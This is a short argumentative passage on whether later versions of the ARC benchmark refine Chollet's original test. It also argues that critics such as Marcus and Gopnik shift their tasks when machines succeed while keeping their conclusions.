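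The evidence favours the view that ARC's later versions refined the original test. They measure what Chollet said in 2019 that a test should measure, and by his own standard, current models' success on the third version is evidence against the gap. It is fairer to accuse critics of moving the test when they name a task as proof that machines lack something, then change the task and keep the conclusion once a machine does it. Critics could easily do this with Marcus's polyester salad and Gopnik's four-year-old. Anyone who still holds Marcus's or Gopnik's conclusion needs to explain why those examples seemed like good evidence at the time.
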